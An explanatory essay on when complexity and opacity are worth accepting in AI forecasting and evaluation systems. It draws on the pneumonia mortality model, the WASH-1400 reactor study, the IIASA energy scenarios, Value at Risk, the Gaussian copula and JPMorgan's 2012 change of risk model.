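# When added complexity and opacity are justified in AI forecasting and evaluation systems

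## What makes a forecasting or evaluation system complex, and what makes it opaque?

AI forecasting systems estimate what will happen, such as whether a borrower will default, how far an epidemic will spread or which candidate will win. AI evaluation systems estimate what something is like now, such as how capable a language model is or how much harm it could do. Some of these systems are formulas that fit on a page. Others have billions of adjustable numbers, and often not even their builders can trace how they produced a particular output. People accept this because the bigger systems are sometimes more accurate. Well before the current wave of AI, statisticians and doctors were arguing about when the extra accuracy is worth the lost understanding.

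Researchers on a health-care project in the mid-1990s wanted to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. They compared a logistic regression with a neural network. The regression multiplies each of a patient's characteristics by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The network passes the same information through layers of simple units, with many weights that a program has adjusted to fit past cases. In lecture slides on the case, Verma and Gill (2021) report an AUROC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for the regression. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The network had a real advantage, ranking nine more pairs in every hundred correctly, but the researchers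 still chose the regression.

The researchers chose the regression over the network because of what a third model, built of readable rules, had learned about asthma. One of its rules said that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because doctors treated asthmatic patients aggressively, and more of them survived. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatics home would have put them in danger. The regression had the same flaw, but the researchers could fix it by changing a single weight by hand. The network had probably learned the same pattern, possibly along with others that the researchers didn't know about.

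Often the gap in accuracy is much narrower. *Deep Learning Versus One Neuron for the Problem of Micro-Earthquake Detection*, a conference abstract, compares a neural network with a logistic regression for detecting small tremors in the Groningen area of the Netherlands. In new data, the neural network found six events and the regression found five. A difference of one event is far too small to show which model is more accurate, but the regression took less time to train.

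The pneumonia model is a forecasting system, and its forecasts are fairly easy to check against whether the patient dies or recovers. Evaluation systems usually lack such an outcome. If an AI judge (a language model used to grade the output of other AI systems) gives an answer seven out of ten, no later event shows that seven was right. We can only compare the grade with someone else's grade or with a measurable consequence that stands in for quality. Ratings of a system's danger fall in between. They imply a forecast of what would happen if people used the system freely, but a developer who takes the rating seriously will prevent the events that would have tested it.

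### Three measures of complexity

Complexity is how much independent structure a model or procedure has, and researchers' measures of it disagree. The easiest measure is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, but many of them may have almost no effect. CovidSim, an epidemic model that the British government partly relied on in spring 2020, has 940 parameters. According to *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations*, from CWI, the Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, only 60 of these mattered and 19 dominated the variation in the model's predictions, with three of them producing half of that variation.

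A second measure tries to count only the structure that affects a model's output. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) vary the uncertain parameters at random over many runs of a model. They then divide the variance of its output into shares due to each parameter alone, to the interaction of each pair, and to interactions among larger groups. They compute two numbers from these shares. The first is the number of influential parameters, defined as those whose total share, including interactions, exceeds 5%. The second is the highest order of interaction needed to account for 99% of the variance.

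Suppose a model has three parameters. The first alone produces 60% of the output variance, the second alone 30%, the two in combination 10%, and the third nothing. Only two of the three parameters are therefore influential. Their separate effects add up to 90%, so reaching the 99% threshold requires including pairs, which makes the order of interaction two. The 99% threshold and the cutoff for counting a parameter as influential are both conventions, and the shares depend on how uncertain the modeller takes each input to be. The calculation can also be infeasible for a model that takes days to run once. Where it is feasible, Puy and colleagues want modellers to do it before they add detail.

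A model can have many parameters but few effective dimensions. The irrigation modules in many global water models contain numerous parameters and equations and take a lot of computing, yet Puy and colleagues report that their output behaves much like a linear regression on the area of irrigated land. They also analyse a model of radioactive leakage from a waste repository, which shows the opposite pattern. It has just ten uncertain parameters, but they interact so heavily that combinations of three do not account for its behaviour.

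Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, instead call a forecasting procedure simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it. They propose checking this by asking users whether they can explain the method, how the model represents earlier knowledge, how its parts relate to each other, and how a forecast would help them decide. They say explicitly that neither the number of variables nor the effort of building the model matters. A model of American presidential elections that gives equal weight to 27 variables therefore counts as simple, since anyone can follow the addition. So does an average of several forecasts, although Brighton and Gigerenzer, writing in the same journal issue, regard combining forecasts as an added complication.

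Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method complex when its users find it hard to follow. This criterion is useful, but whether someone can explain a method depends on the person as much as on the method's structure. The same model could be simple in a statistics department and complex in a ministry. The criterion is therefore closer to a test of opacity, which is the inability of a given person to tell why a system produced its output. Green and Armstrong's finding that complex methods forecast worse is thus about methods that users find hard to follow, which are not necessarily those with a complex structure.

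### Why more structure can make a forecast worse

Suppose a clinic counts 9, 12 and 9 admissions in three successive weeks and wants a forecast for the fourth. The average of the three counts predicts 10. A curve with a squared term can pass exactly through all three points, but it predicts 0 for the fourth week. If 11 patients then arrive, the average is off by 1 and the curve is off by 11. The curve does worse because it fits random variation that does not recur, which is called overfitting.

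Statisticians split the expected error into two parts. Imagine collecting the three weeks of data over and over, with fresh random noise each time. Bias is how far off a method's forecasts would be on average. Variance is how much they would scatter from one collection to the next. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, leaving aside noise in the fourth week itself, which no method removes. If the noise in each weekly count has a variance of 3, the sums for the clinic come out like this:

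| Method | Underlying rate constant | Underlying rate rising by 4 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three weeks | 0 + 1 = 1 | 64 + 1 = 65 |
| Straight line | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Curve with a squared term | 0 + 57 = 57 | 0 + 57 = 57 |

When the rate is constant, the average is easily the most accurate. When the rate is rising, the average lags by 8 patients, which gives it a squared bias of 64, and even the curve does better. The straight line does best in that case because it has just enough structure to follow the trend. With a longer record, the variances would shrink and extra structure would add less error. Whether added complexity helps therefore depends on the process being forecast and the amount of data, not on the model alone.

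Modellers cannot always calculate both parts of this sum. Puy and colleagues point out that models of new epidemics or nuclear waste often have no observations to check against at the required scale, so their builders can calculate how widely the estimates vary but not how far they are from the true values.

Some neural networks fit their training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict new cases well, so a huge parameter count doesn't prove overfitting. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) lists this "benign overfitting" among the phenomena that researchers are still trying to explain. The usual safeguard is an out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in building or tuning the model. Stein and Raidl describe how researchers hold back a test set, then adjust the settings and train again if the network does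 badly on it. Each repetition makes the test a little less independent, because the researchers are now tuning the network to it.

### What the accuracy scores measure

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This is easier than it sounds. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

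The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the place described above, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, while one who was certain and right every day would score 0.

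AUROC, the score used in the pneumonia case, depends only on how a model ranks patients, and random guessing would score 0.5. Halving every probability the network produced would leave its AUROC at 0.86, but a patient with a 40% risk of death would then appear to have a 20% risk. A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that a model can rank patients by risk, but no evidence that its probabilities are accurate.

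None of these scores would have exposed the asthma problem. Asthmatic patients in the old records did die less often, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have looked accurate on held-back records too. The rating becomes dangerous when a hospital acts on it and withdraws the care that kept those patients alive. This is distribution shift, a change between the conditions a model was built on and those it is used in. Here, using the model would cause the shift, but more often the cause is something external, such as a new treatment or a new strain of a disease. Testing on old data cannot detect a shift that hasn't happened yet. A doctor had a chance of spotting the danger in advance with a readable model, but not with the network.

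### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of opacity in machine learning separates three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state does not disclose how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, because reading code and statistics is a specialist skill. The third is mathematical, where a system combines so many quantities in such complex ways that people cannot follow the calculation even with full access to the system. Disclosure addresses secrecy and training addresses lack of expertise, but neither does much about the third source.

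Even professionals can lack the expertise to understand the models they work with, including models that are open to inspection, such as regressions. Green and Armstrong describe a large firm that had paid an outside vendor heavily for a model of how advertising affects market share. The vendor even ran courses on the model, but none of the analysts interviewed could explain how it worked. Green and Armstrong also cite an experiment in which Soyer and Hogarth asked 90 economists at leading universities to interpret standard regression summaries. About two-thirds of the answers to the relevant questions were substantively wrong.

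The standard definition of the mathematical kind of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the output deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Humphreys puts most computer simulations in this stronger class because no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce the calculations.

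The definition leaves much to judgement, because what counts as relevant varies with the process and the person. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Humphreys also concedes that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, so "never" seems to mean never with current methods. Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) calls the definition too narrow, and Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) argues that it leaves out some opacity in simulations and machine learning that does not arise from any limitation of the person looking.

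Stein and Raidl distinguish two further kinds of opacity in neural networks: prediction opacity (nobody knows which real-world patterns the finished network encodes) and learning opacity (nobody fully understands how training produced it). Learning opacity remains even though the designers have complete access to the training process. Stein and Raidl attribute it to three features of training. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to quite different networks, each adjustment affects the next, and the path depends on the particular training data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

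### Complexity without opacity, and the reverse

Complexity is one of several causes of opacity, and either can occur without the other. A three-line formula that a vendor keeps secret is simple but opaque to everyone outside the company. The 27-variable election model has more parts than most regressions but is fully transparent.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system's transparency doesn't depend only on whether its rules were written by hand or learned. It sorts government systems into five classes. The first two are hand-coded rules and "glass-box" models, whose learned logic an expert can inspect. Even in these classes, thousands of intersecting rules, or a linear regression with thousands of variables, can be too much for a person to hold in mind, although each rule or variable is readable on its own.

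It is less clear how much accuracy one must give up for an interpretable model, one whose actual workings a competent user can follow. Rystrøm and colleagues call the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability a technical inevitability, and add that constrained models may reach acceptable accuracy by serving the majority and neglecting minorities. Later work on the pneumonia problem suggests otherwise. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, describes generalized additive models, which add up a separate readable curve for each characteristic, and reports that they appear to be as accurate as neural networks on health-care problems. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the abstract's claim covers one field, where the data come as a table of named characteristics, while Rystrøm and colleagues locate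 the advantage of black-box systems mainly in high-dimensional or unstructured material, such as images.

### What opacity can cost

The additive model also revealed errors nobody had been looking for. It showed the same misleading pattern for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease as for asthmatics. The researchers had rejected the network of the 1990s because they feared it contained unknown errors. They believe it had learned these patterns too, and that they missed them because the rule-based model happened to contain no rules about either condition.

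Opaque systems are also harder to repair. In the regression, correcting for asthma meant changing one weight. Rystrøm and colleagues contrast this kind of legibility with a résumé screener that Amazon trained on ten years of applications and later scrapped. It marked down applicants whose résumés referred to women's colleges or women's sports, and there was no single biased rule that an auditor could find and delete. Auditors of such a system have to infer the fault by testing its outputs.

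Opacity also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a system's decisions. A person refused a benefit cannot contest the reason if nobody can state it, and a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the decision, may only approximate what the system did. Green and Armstrong similarly argue that simplicity in forecasting helps people detect mistakes, important omissions and fraud.

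Of the problems associated with opacity, unclear responsibility is the hardest to attribute to opacity alone. When a model built by one company from another's data gives a harmful result, the official who relied on it, the agency that bought it and the vendor can each blame someone else, and if nobody can reconstruct the decision, nobody can settle who is responsible. But Rystrøm and colleagues find that accountability is already less clear with glass-box models, and even with hand-coded ones. Their examples include benefits systems in Florida, Texas and California, where the failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly, even though an expert could have read the code.

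## How have institutions been misled by complex risk models?

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided to calculate how likely a nuclear reactor was to suffer a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and collapses. No commercial reactor of the usual American type had ever melted, so engineers would have to work out the probability from the chances of individual failures, such as a valve sticking or a pump not starting. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety advisers, was persuaded but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which appeared in October 1975.

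Its engineers drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward through what might follow. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If two open valves sit on parallel branches of a pipe, both have to close to stop the flow, so the engineers multiplied the probabilities of each closing. If either of two failures would be enough, the combined probability is roughly the sum of their probabilities.

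Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only when the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance crew's mistake, they fail together about one time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can happen in many ways in a reactor.

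The study estimated that a reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. After two years of controversy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor safety, appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others were new to the dispute.

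Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the worst mathematics in the treatment of common causes. One calculation concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when operators insert them. The study's engineers wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They knew that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred took the other rods with it, the figure would be once in a million (10⁻⁶). The engineers treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product:

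√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds gives about once in two million, 500 times higher. Nobody had evidence for preferring one kind of average to the other, and the lower bound was absurd because rods in the same reactor have so much in common. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They thought the engineers should have reported a range and carried it through the rest of the calculation.

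The study omitted other uncertainties. The engineers studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more, although many of those lacked an automatic pump trip that cut one of the calculated risks tenfold. They derived some probability distributions from only a few data points. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the total risk as the study claimed.

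None of this showed that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. Some of its assumptions were too pessimistic. For example, it ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the errors cancelled out. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen's group might have the risk right but had greatly understated the uncertainty. On the industry's side, the contractor Science Applications judged in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too narrow. A report from the Electric Power Research Institute conceded only that the bounds were "perhaps understated", according to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981).

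Nobody caught these problems before publication, partly because reviewers had trouble following any calculation from beginning to end. Lewis and colleagues called the report "inscrutable". According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary, the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent criticism. The critics were partly responsible too, because serious technical comments arrived among a great many that contained no analysis, and some of the commission's staff had stopped distinguishing between the two. The public and policymakers mostly read the executive summary, which played down the uncertainty.

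The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later withdrew its endorsement of that summary. It said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The commission kept the method, as the reviewers had urged, and now gives probabilistic risk assessment a major role in regulation.

The method was useful for comparing risks, but the commission put too much trust in the study's estimate of total risk and made too little use of its ranking. The study had ranked small leaks and human error among the important contributors to a core melt, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this. Six months after their report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators misread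 what was happening.

### The IIASA energy scenarios

The reactor engineers had failure records for many of their components. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East–West institute near Vienna, had much less evidence when they tried to describe the world's energy supply up to 2030. Their study ran for more than seven years and ended in an 850-page technical report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981). According to *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), the study took 225 person-years and cost $6.5 million.

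The institute used three computer models. One projected how much energy each of seven world regions would need. Another, called MESSAGE, searched for the cheapest way to supply it, subject to limits on how fast each region could mine coal, import oil or build power stations. The third calculated the investment required. A widely published diagram showed results passing among the three models until they were consistent. The institute drew conclusions it called robust from two scenarios, one with high economic growth and one with low. One of these conclusions implied that the world would have to build a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years.

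Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models. He tried to reproduce their output with a hand calculator by using as much of the cheapest energy source as the input file allowed, then moving to the next cheapest until demand was met. For electricity in Western Europe, Japan and the other countries in their region, the order was hydroelectric power, conventional nuclear reactors, breeder reactors (which produce more fuel than they use), and then coal. Keepin's curves matched the published scenarios almost exactly for most of the fifty years. MESSAGE had thousands of variables but behaved like a far simpler model, as did the irrigation modules that Puy and colleagues examined.

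The limits determined most of the result. For new power stations the institute calculated them mainly from one equation,

yₜ = γyₜ₋₁ + g,

where yₜ is the capacity that a region may add in period t, γ is a growth factor and g is a starting amount. With γ above 1, the permitted additions grow exponentially. Once a technology became even slightly cheaper than its rivals, the program built it as fast as the equation allowed. The dramatic rise of the breeder reactor was therefore largely a consequence of the values that somebody had typed in for γ, g and the starting year.

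The breeder's cost advantage was also tiny. The institute assumed that a jump in uranium prices in 2005 would raise the cost of electricity from conventional reactors from $136 to $146 per kilowatt-year, compared with $143 for the breeder. This 2% advantage, a quarter of a century away, was enough for the program to phase out one kind of reactor and build the other as fast as possible. In the low scenario for Latin America, the institute had placed just 1.6% of the available uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that raising this to 8.7% would have kept breeders out altogether.

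Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984) that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models. They said the models were meant to keep a large set of assumptions consistent, not to predict the future. If coal experts spent months deciding how much coal a region could produce, they argued, it was not a flaw that the answer then appeared in the output. They also saw the tightness of the limits as a discovery, because it showed how few options the world had. They defended breeder reactors by arguing that, regardless of the model's results, conventional reactors would run short of uranium after 2020 or 2030.

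Häfele and Rogner also found a mistake in Keepin's work. He had claimed that in North America a 16% rise in nuclear costs, along with a 7% increase in the limit on coal mining, would eliminate nuclear power by 2030. But the 7% was a total over fifty years, and in 2030 his version needed almost 40% more coal than the limit allowed. When Häfele and Rogner reran MESSAGE with the cost increase and a 7% higher limit, the results still included nuclear power.

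But it survived at only about a third of its former size, with average output falling from 491 to 160 gigawatts. The rerun therefore refutes Keepin's most striking example but supports his broader point that modest changes in uncertain costs could transform the result. It is reasonable to argue that the models only enforced consistency, but the institute's conclusions then depend on its assumptions, some of which *Energy in a Finite World* itself described as "guesstimates".

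Outsiders had little chance of noticing these problems. An earlier critic had examined the models before the detailed, 570-page documentation appeared. In the mid-1970s, the institute's own researchers had found that an energy source's share of supply could range from zero to over 70% when they varied its costs, but Keepin found no mention of those tests in the later reports. The loop in the diagram was also incomplete, because nobody fed the investment model's results back into the projection of demand. Häfele and Rogner replied, correctly, that the book had disclosed this on page 403.

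*A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), a journal article, repeated the central finding that the modellers had in effect prescribed several main results in the input data. Keepin and the sociologist Brian Wynne also published a short account in *Nature* that year. *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1992) still discussed the effects of their criticism nearly a decade later.

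### Value at Risk and Long-Term Capital Management

Banks have far more data than energy forecasters, since markets produce new prices every day. In the early 1990s J.P. Morgan developed Value at Risk (VaR), which uses those prices to estimate a single figure, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Edward Chancellor writes in *Institutional Investor* that VaR appealed to banks because they had started to hold large amounts of tradable securities in place of loans, and their managers wanted to know how many dollars they could lose in a bad market.

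Take a portfolio with $40 million in shares and $60 million in bonds. On a typical day the shares move by 2% and the bonds by 1%, so their standard deviations (the usual measure of how much a value fluctuates) are $0.8 million and $0.6 million. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio, in millions of dollars, is

√(0.8² + 0.6² + 2ρ × 0.8 × 0.6),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. It runs from −1, when they always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. If ρ is 0, the result is $1 million. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, puts 1% of days more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Ignoring the small average gain, the one-day VaR at 99% confidence is therefore $2.33 million, and the portfolio should lose more than this on two or three trading days a year.

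If the records showed that bonds tended to rise when shares fell, with ρ at −0.5, VaR would drop to $1.68 million. If a panic then made investors sell everything at once and ρ went to 1, VaR would rise to $3.26 million, nearly twice as much, although the bank had not bought or sold anything. VaR also does not measure how large the losses will be on the worst days. Losses of $3 million and $60 million both count as exceeding $2.33 million.

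Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund whose partners included the Nobel laureates Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, depended heavily on correlations holding steady. Its traders looked for pairs of similar securities whose prices had drifted apart, such as two US government bonds with almost the same maturity. They bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, which meant borrowing it, selling it and having to buy it back later. If the prices converged, the fund made a small profit, whatever happened to bond prices in general. It borrowed on a huge scale to make these small profits worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had a little under $5 billion of its own money and assets of about $125 billion, so a 4% fall in their value would have wiped it out.

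A paired trade looks very safe when its two sides are highly correlated. If each side has a daily standard deviation of $10 million and the correlation is 0.99, gains on one side nearly cancel losses on the other, and the pair's standard deviation is only $1.4 million. If the correlation slips to 0.9, which is still high, the pair's standard deviation rises to $4.5 million. A fund that had used the lower figure to decide how much to borrow would then be running about three times the risk it intended.

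In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded securities, which the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had sold short. Prices that should have converged moved apart in many markets at once, so trades that had looked unrelated lost money together. In a study published in 2000, the economist Philippe Jorion put the fund's loss that month at $1.71 billion and its expected monthly standard deviation at $206 million. Under a normal distribution, a loss more than eight times the standard deviation should not happen in the lifetime of the universe, so the distribution was evidently wrong. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

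The fund's lenders could have stopped it much earlier by lending less. But it was secretive, each bank saw mainly its own dealings with it, and the partners' reputations discouraged awkward questions. Partly because of the fund's success, other traders had copied its positions, and when they sold, they pushed prices further against it. No one could have found this danger in records from calmer years.

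### Regulators adopt the banks' own models

By the time the fund failed, regulators had built VaR into their rules. A bank must fund part of its business with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities adopt, originally set capital requirements by fixed formulas. In 1996 it let banks use their own models to calculate their market risk. *Anticipating the Unthinkable* (Fanto, 2009) describes the standard as VaR at 99% confidence over ten days.

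Banks often got the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which assumes that one day's losses don't affect the next day's. The rules then multiplied the result by at least three. For the portfolio above, that comes to about $22 million of capital with a correlation of 0 and about $16 million with a correlation of −0.5. A bank that could justify the lower correlation would free about $6 million for other uses, so it had a reason to prefer the model that made its portfolio look safer. Supervisors raised the multiplier for banks whose losses exceeded VaR too often in backtests, but only after the losses had occurred.

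After Long-Term Capital Management failed, regulators let the largest banks model more kinds of risk. Under Basel II, these banks could also model the risk that borrowers would default and the risk of events such as fraud, system breakdowns and terrorism. The confidence level for losses over one year rose to 99.9%, meaning a loss that a bank should exceed once in a thousand years. Chancellor cites an example from a book by Riccardo Rebonato, a risk manager at the Royal Bank of Scotland, in which a bank used five years of data to estimate a loss expected once in 2,000 years. No bank has enough history to check such an estimate, so the result depends almost entirely on the shape of the assumed distribution.

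In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave the largest investment banks similar freedom in 2004. Scientific American's December 2008 editorial *After the Crash* blames this decision for letting firms police themselves with their own software during a housing bubble. How much the decision increased their borrowing is still disputed. Basel II can't have contributed much to American banks' losses, because it began to apply to them only in 2009.

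### The Gaussian copula

Many of those losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses. Investors in the top layer lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so their risk depends mainly on how likely many borrowers are to default together.

In 2000 the statistician David X. Li published a convenient way to answer it. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Li's used the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. In the version that banks most often used, each borrower i has an unobserved financial health

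Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where M stands for the state of the economy, which affects everyone, and Zᵢ for the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to give the right individual probability. For a 5% chance of default it is −1.645. The joint probability that all n borrowers default is then

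Φ(−1.645, …, −1.645; ρ),

where Φ is the probability that n normal variables with correlation ρ all fall below their thresholds.

Consider five loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, all five fail with probability 0.05⁵, or once in 3.2 million times. If they are perfectly linked, one default means five, and they all fail once in 20 times. The copula fills in the values between:

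| Correlation (ρ) | All five loans default about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200,000 |
| 0.1 | 130,000 |
| 0.3 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 640 |
| 1 | 20 |

Each loan has a 5% chance of default in every row. An investor who loses money only if all five default could know those individual risks exactly and still underestimate the chance of a loss by a factor of thirty if they mistook a correlation of 0.3 for one of 0.1. Modellers could not observe the correlation directly, so they had to infer it from market prices or past defaults, and recent data included no nationwide fall in American house prices. Chancellor points out that the rating agencies' models of subprime mortgages assumed that prices would keep rising.

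The formula also holds the correlation ρ constant. In a housing crash, falling prices cause defaults, the resulting forced sales push prices down further, and seemingly unrelated borrowers get into trouble together. Even with a fairly high ρ, the Gaussian copula treats the most extreme outcomes as close to independent, which poorly describes a panic. Banks made matters worse by pooling the lower layers of many mortgage securities into new CDOs, whose supposedly safe top layers all depended on the same housing market. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

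This model is very simple by the measures in the previous section. Its formula fits on one line, and a graduate student could program it in an afternoon. The simplicity was part of its appeal, since traders could discuss a complicated security by quoting a single correlation. The opacity was mostly in the securities, which could depend on thousands of mortgages that no investor had examined. The formula let investors and rating agencies put a precise figure on these securities without understanding them.

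### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

JPMorgan, where VaR originated, came through the financial crisis better than most banks. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, exceeded its VaR limit because traders in London had built up a large collection of bets on whether companies would default. The losses from these bets pushed the whole bank over its limit too.

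The office could have reduced its positions, but at the end of January the bank instead approved a new VaR model that the office's staff had been developing. According to a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee, the change cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and left room for more trading. The traders used that room, and the bank eventually lost over $6 billion.

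Part of the reduction in estimated risk seems to have come from an arithmetic error. JPMorgan's investigators found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff copied data between by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, a spreadsheet should have divided the difference between the old and new values by their average, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate goes from 4% to 6%, the correct result is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would produce 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The error made every change look half as large as it was, so the market looked less volatile.

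The investigators found some evidence that the bank's model review team had hurried under pressure from the office. A sudden halving of measured risk should have prompted a search for errors, but it was also what the office needed. In May the bank went back to its old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Competent banks can calculate very different risk figures for the same portfolio. In January 2013, the Basel Committee published a comparison for which 15 banks had calculated the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios, so differences in actual risk could not explain any variation in their results. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of the gap arose because national supervisors had imposed different multipliers, but much of it came from modelling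 choices, such as how many years of data to use and how to weight them.

The exercise undermines comparisons between real banks. An investor who saw that one bank held half as much capital as another against its trading could not tell whether the first bank took less risk or used a model that produced lower risk estimates. The exercise doesn't show which bank was right, because the portfolios were hypothetical and never made or lost money. The Committee has since tightened its rules on what banks may model.

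### How much of the harm came from the models?

Emanuel Derman, a physicist and one of Wall Street's best-known modellers, argued at a conference in New York that models were not responsible for the financial crisis, but that the people using them needed to remember their shortcomings, as the trade magazine *Risk* reported in *Quant Congress: Don't confuse models with reality, says Derman*. In early 2009 he and Paul Wilmott, another prominent modeller, had published a manifesto with a Hippocratic oath for modellers, which commits them to stating their assumptions openly and giving users no false comfort about accuracy.

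Good evidence supports Derman's view. Long-Term Capital Management could have survived its bad forecasts if it had borrowed less. JPMorgan's traders were already over their limit when the bank changed the model. During the housing boom, according to Scientific American, traders entered optimistic assumptions to avoid setting off alarms, which suggests that the alarms worked well enough to restrict them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed modellers who had used the Gaussian copula and found that many knew its faults well. They kept using it because everyone else did, and because their firms' accounts and bonuses had come to depend on it.

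The models and the incentives are hard to separate cleanly, however. Long-Term Capital Management borrowed as much as it did partly because its models made the trades look safe. Regulators tied capital requirements to VaR, which gave banks a financial interest in low estimates. A limit on total borrowing is cruder than a limit on VaR, but a trader can't get around it by revising a correlation in the model. Fanto blames unreliable models, the failure to supplement them with other methods, poor governance inside firms and weak supervision. Better behaviour would have prevented much of the damage, but an institution that relies on a model has to plan for how people are likely to behave.

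In the reactor study and the financial cases, modellers' most serious technical error was to underestimate how often control rods, bond trades or mortgages would go wrong together. This is a natural mistake when working from ordinary records, because most failures in ordinary times are separate. Adding more detail about each component doesn't correct it. The energy scenarios had a different weakness, sensitivity to assumed costs and limits, which could be exposed with a hand calculator.

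The evidence of actual harm also varies. The losses at JPMorgan and Long-Term Capital Management are publicly documented. The reactor study may even have overestimated the risk of a core melt, and its fault was overstating the precision of its estimates. The IIASA researchers denied having made a forecast.

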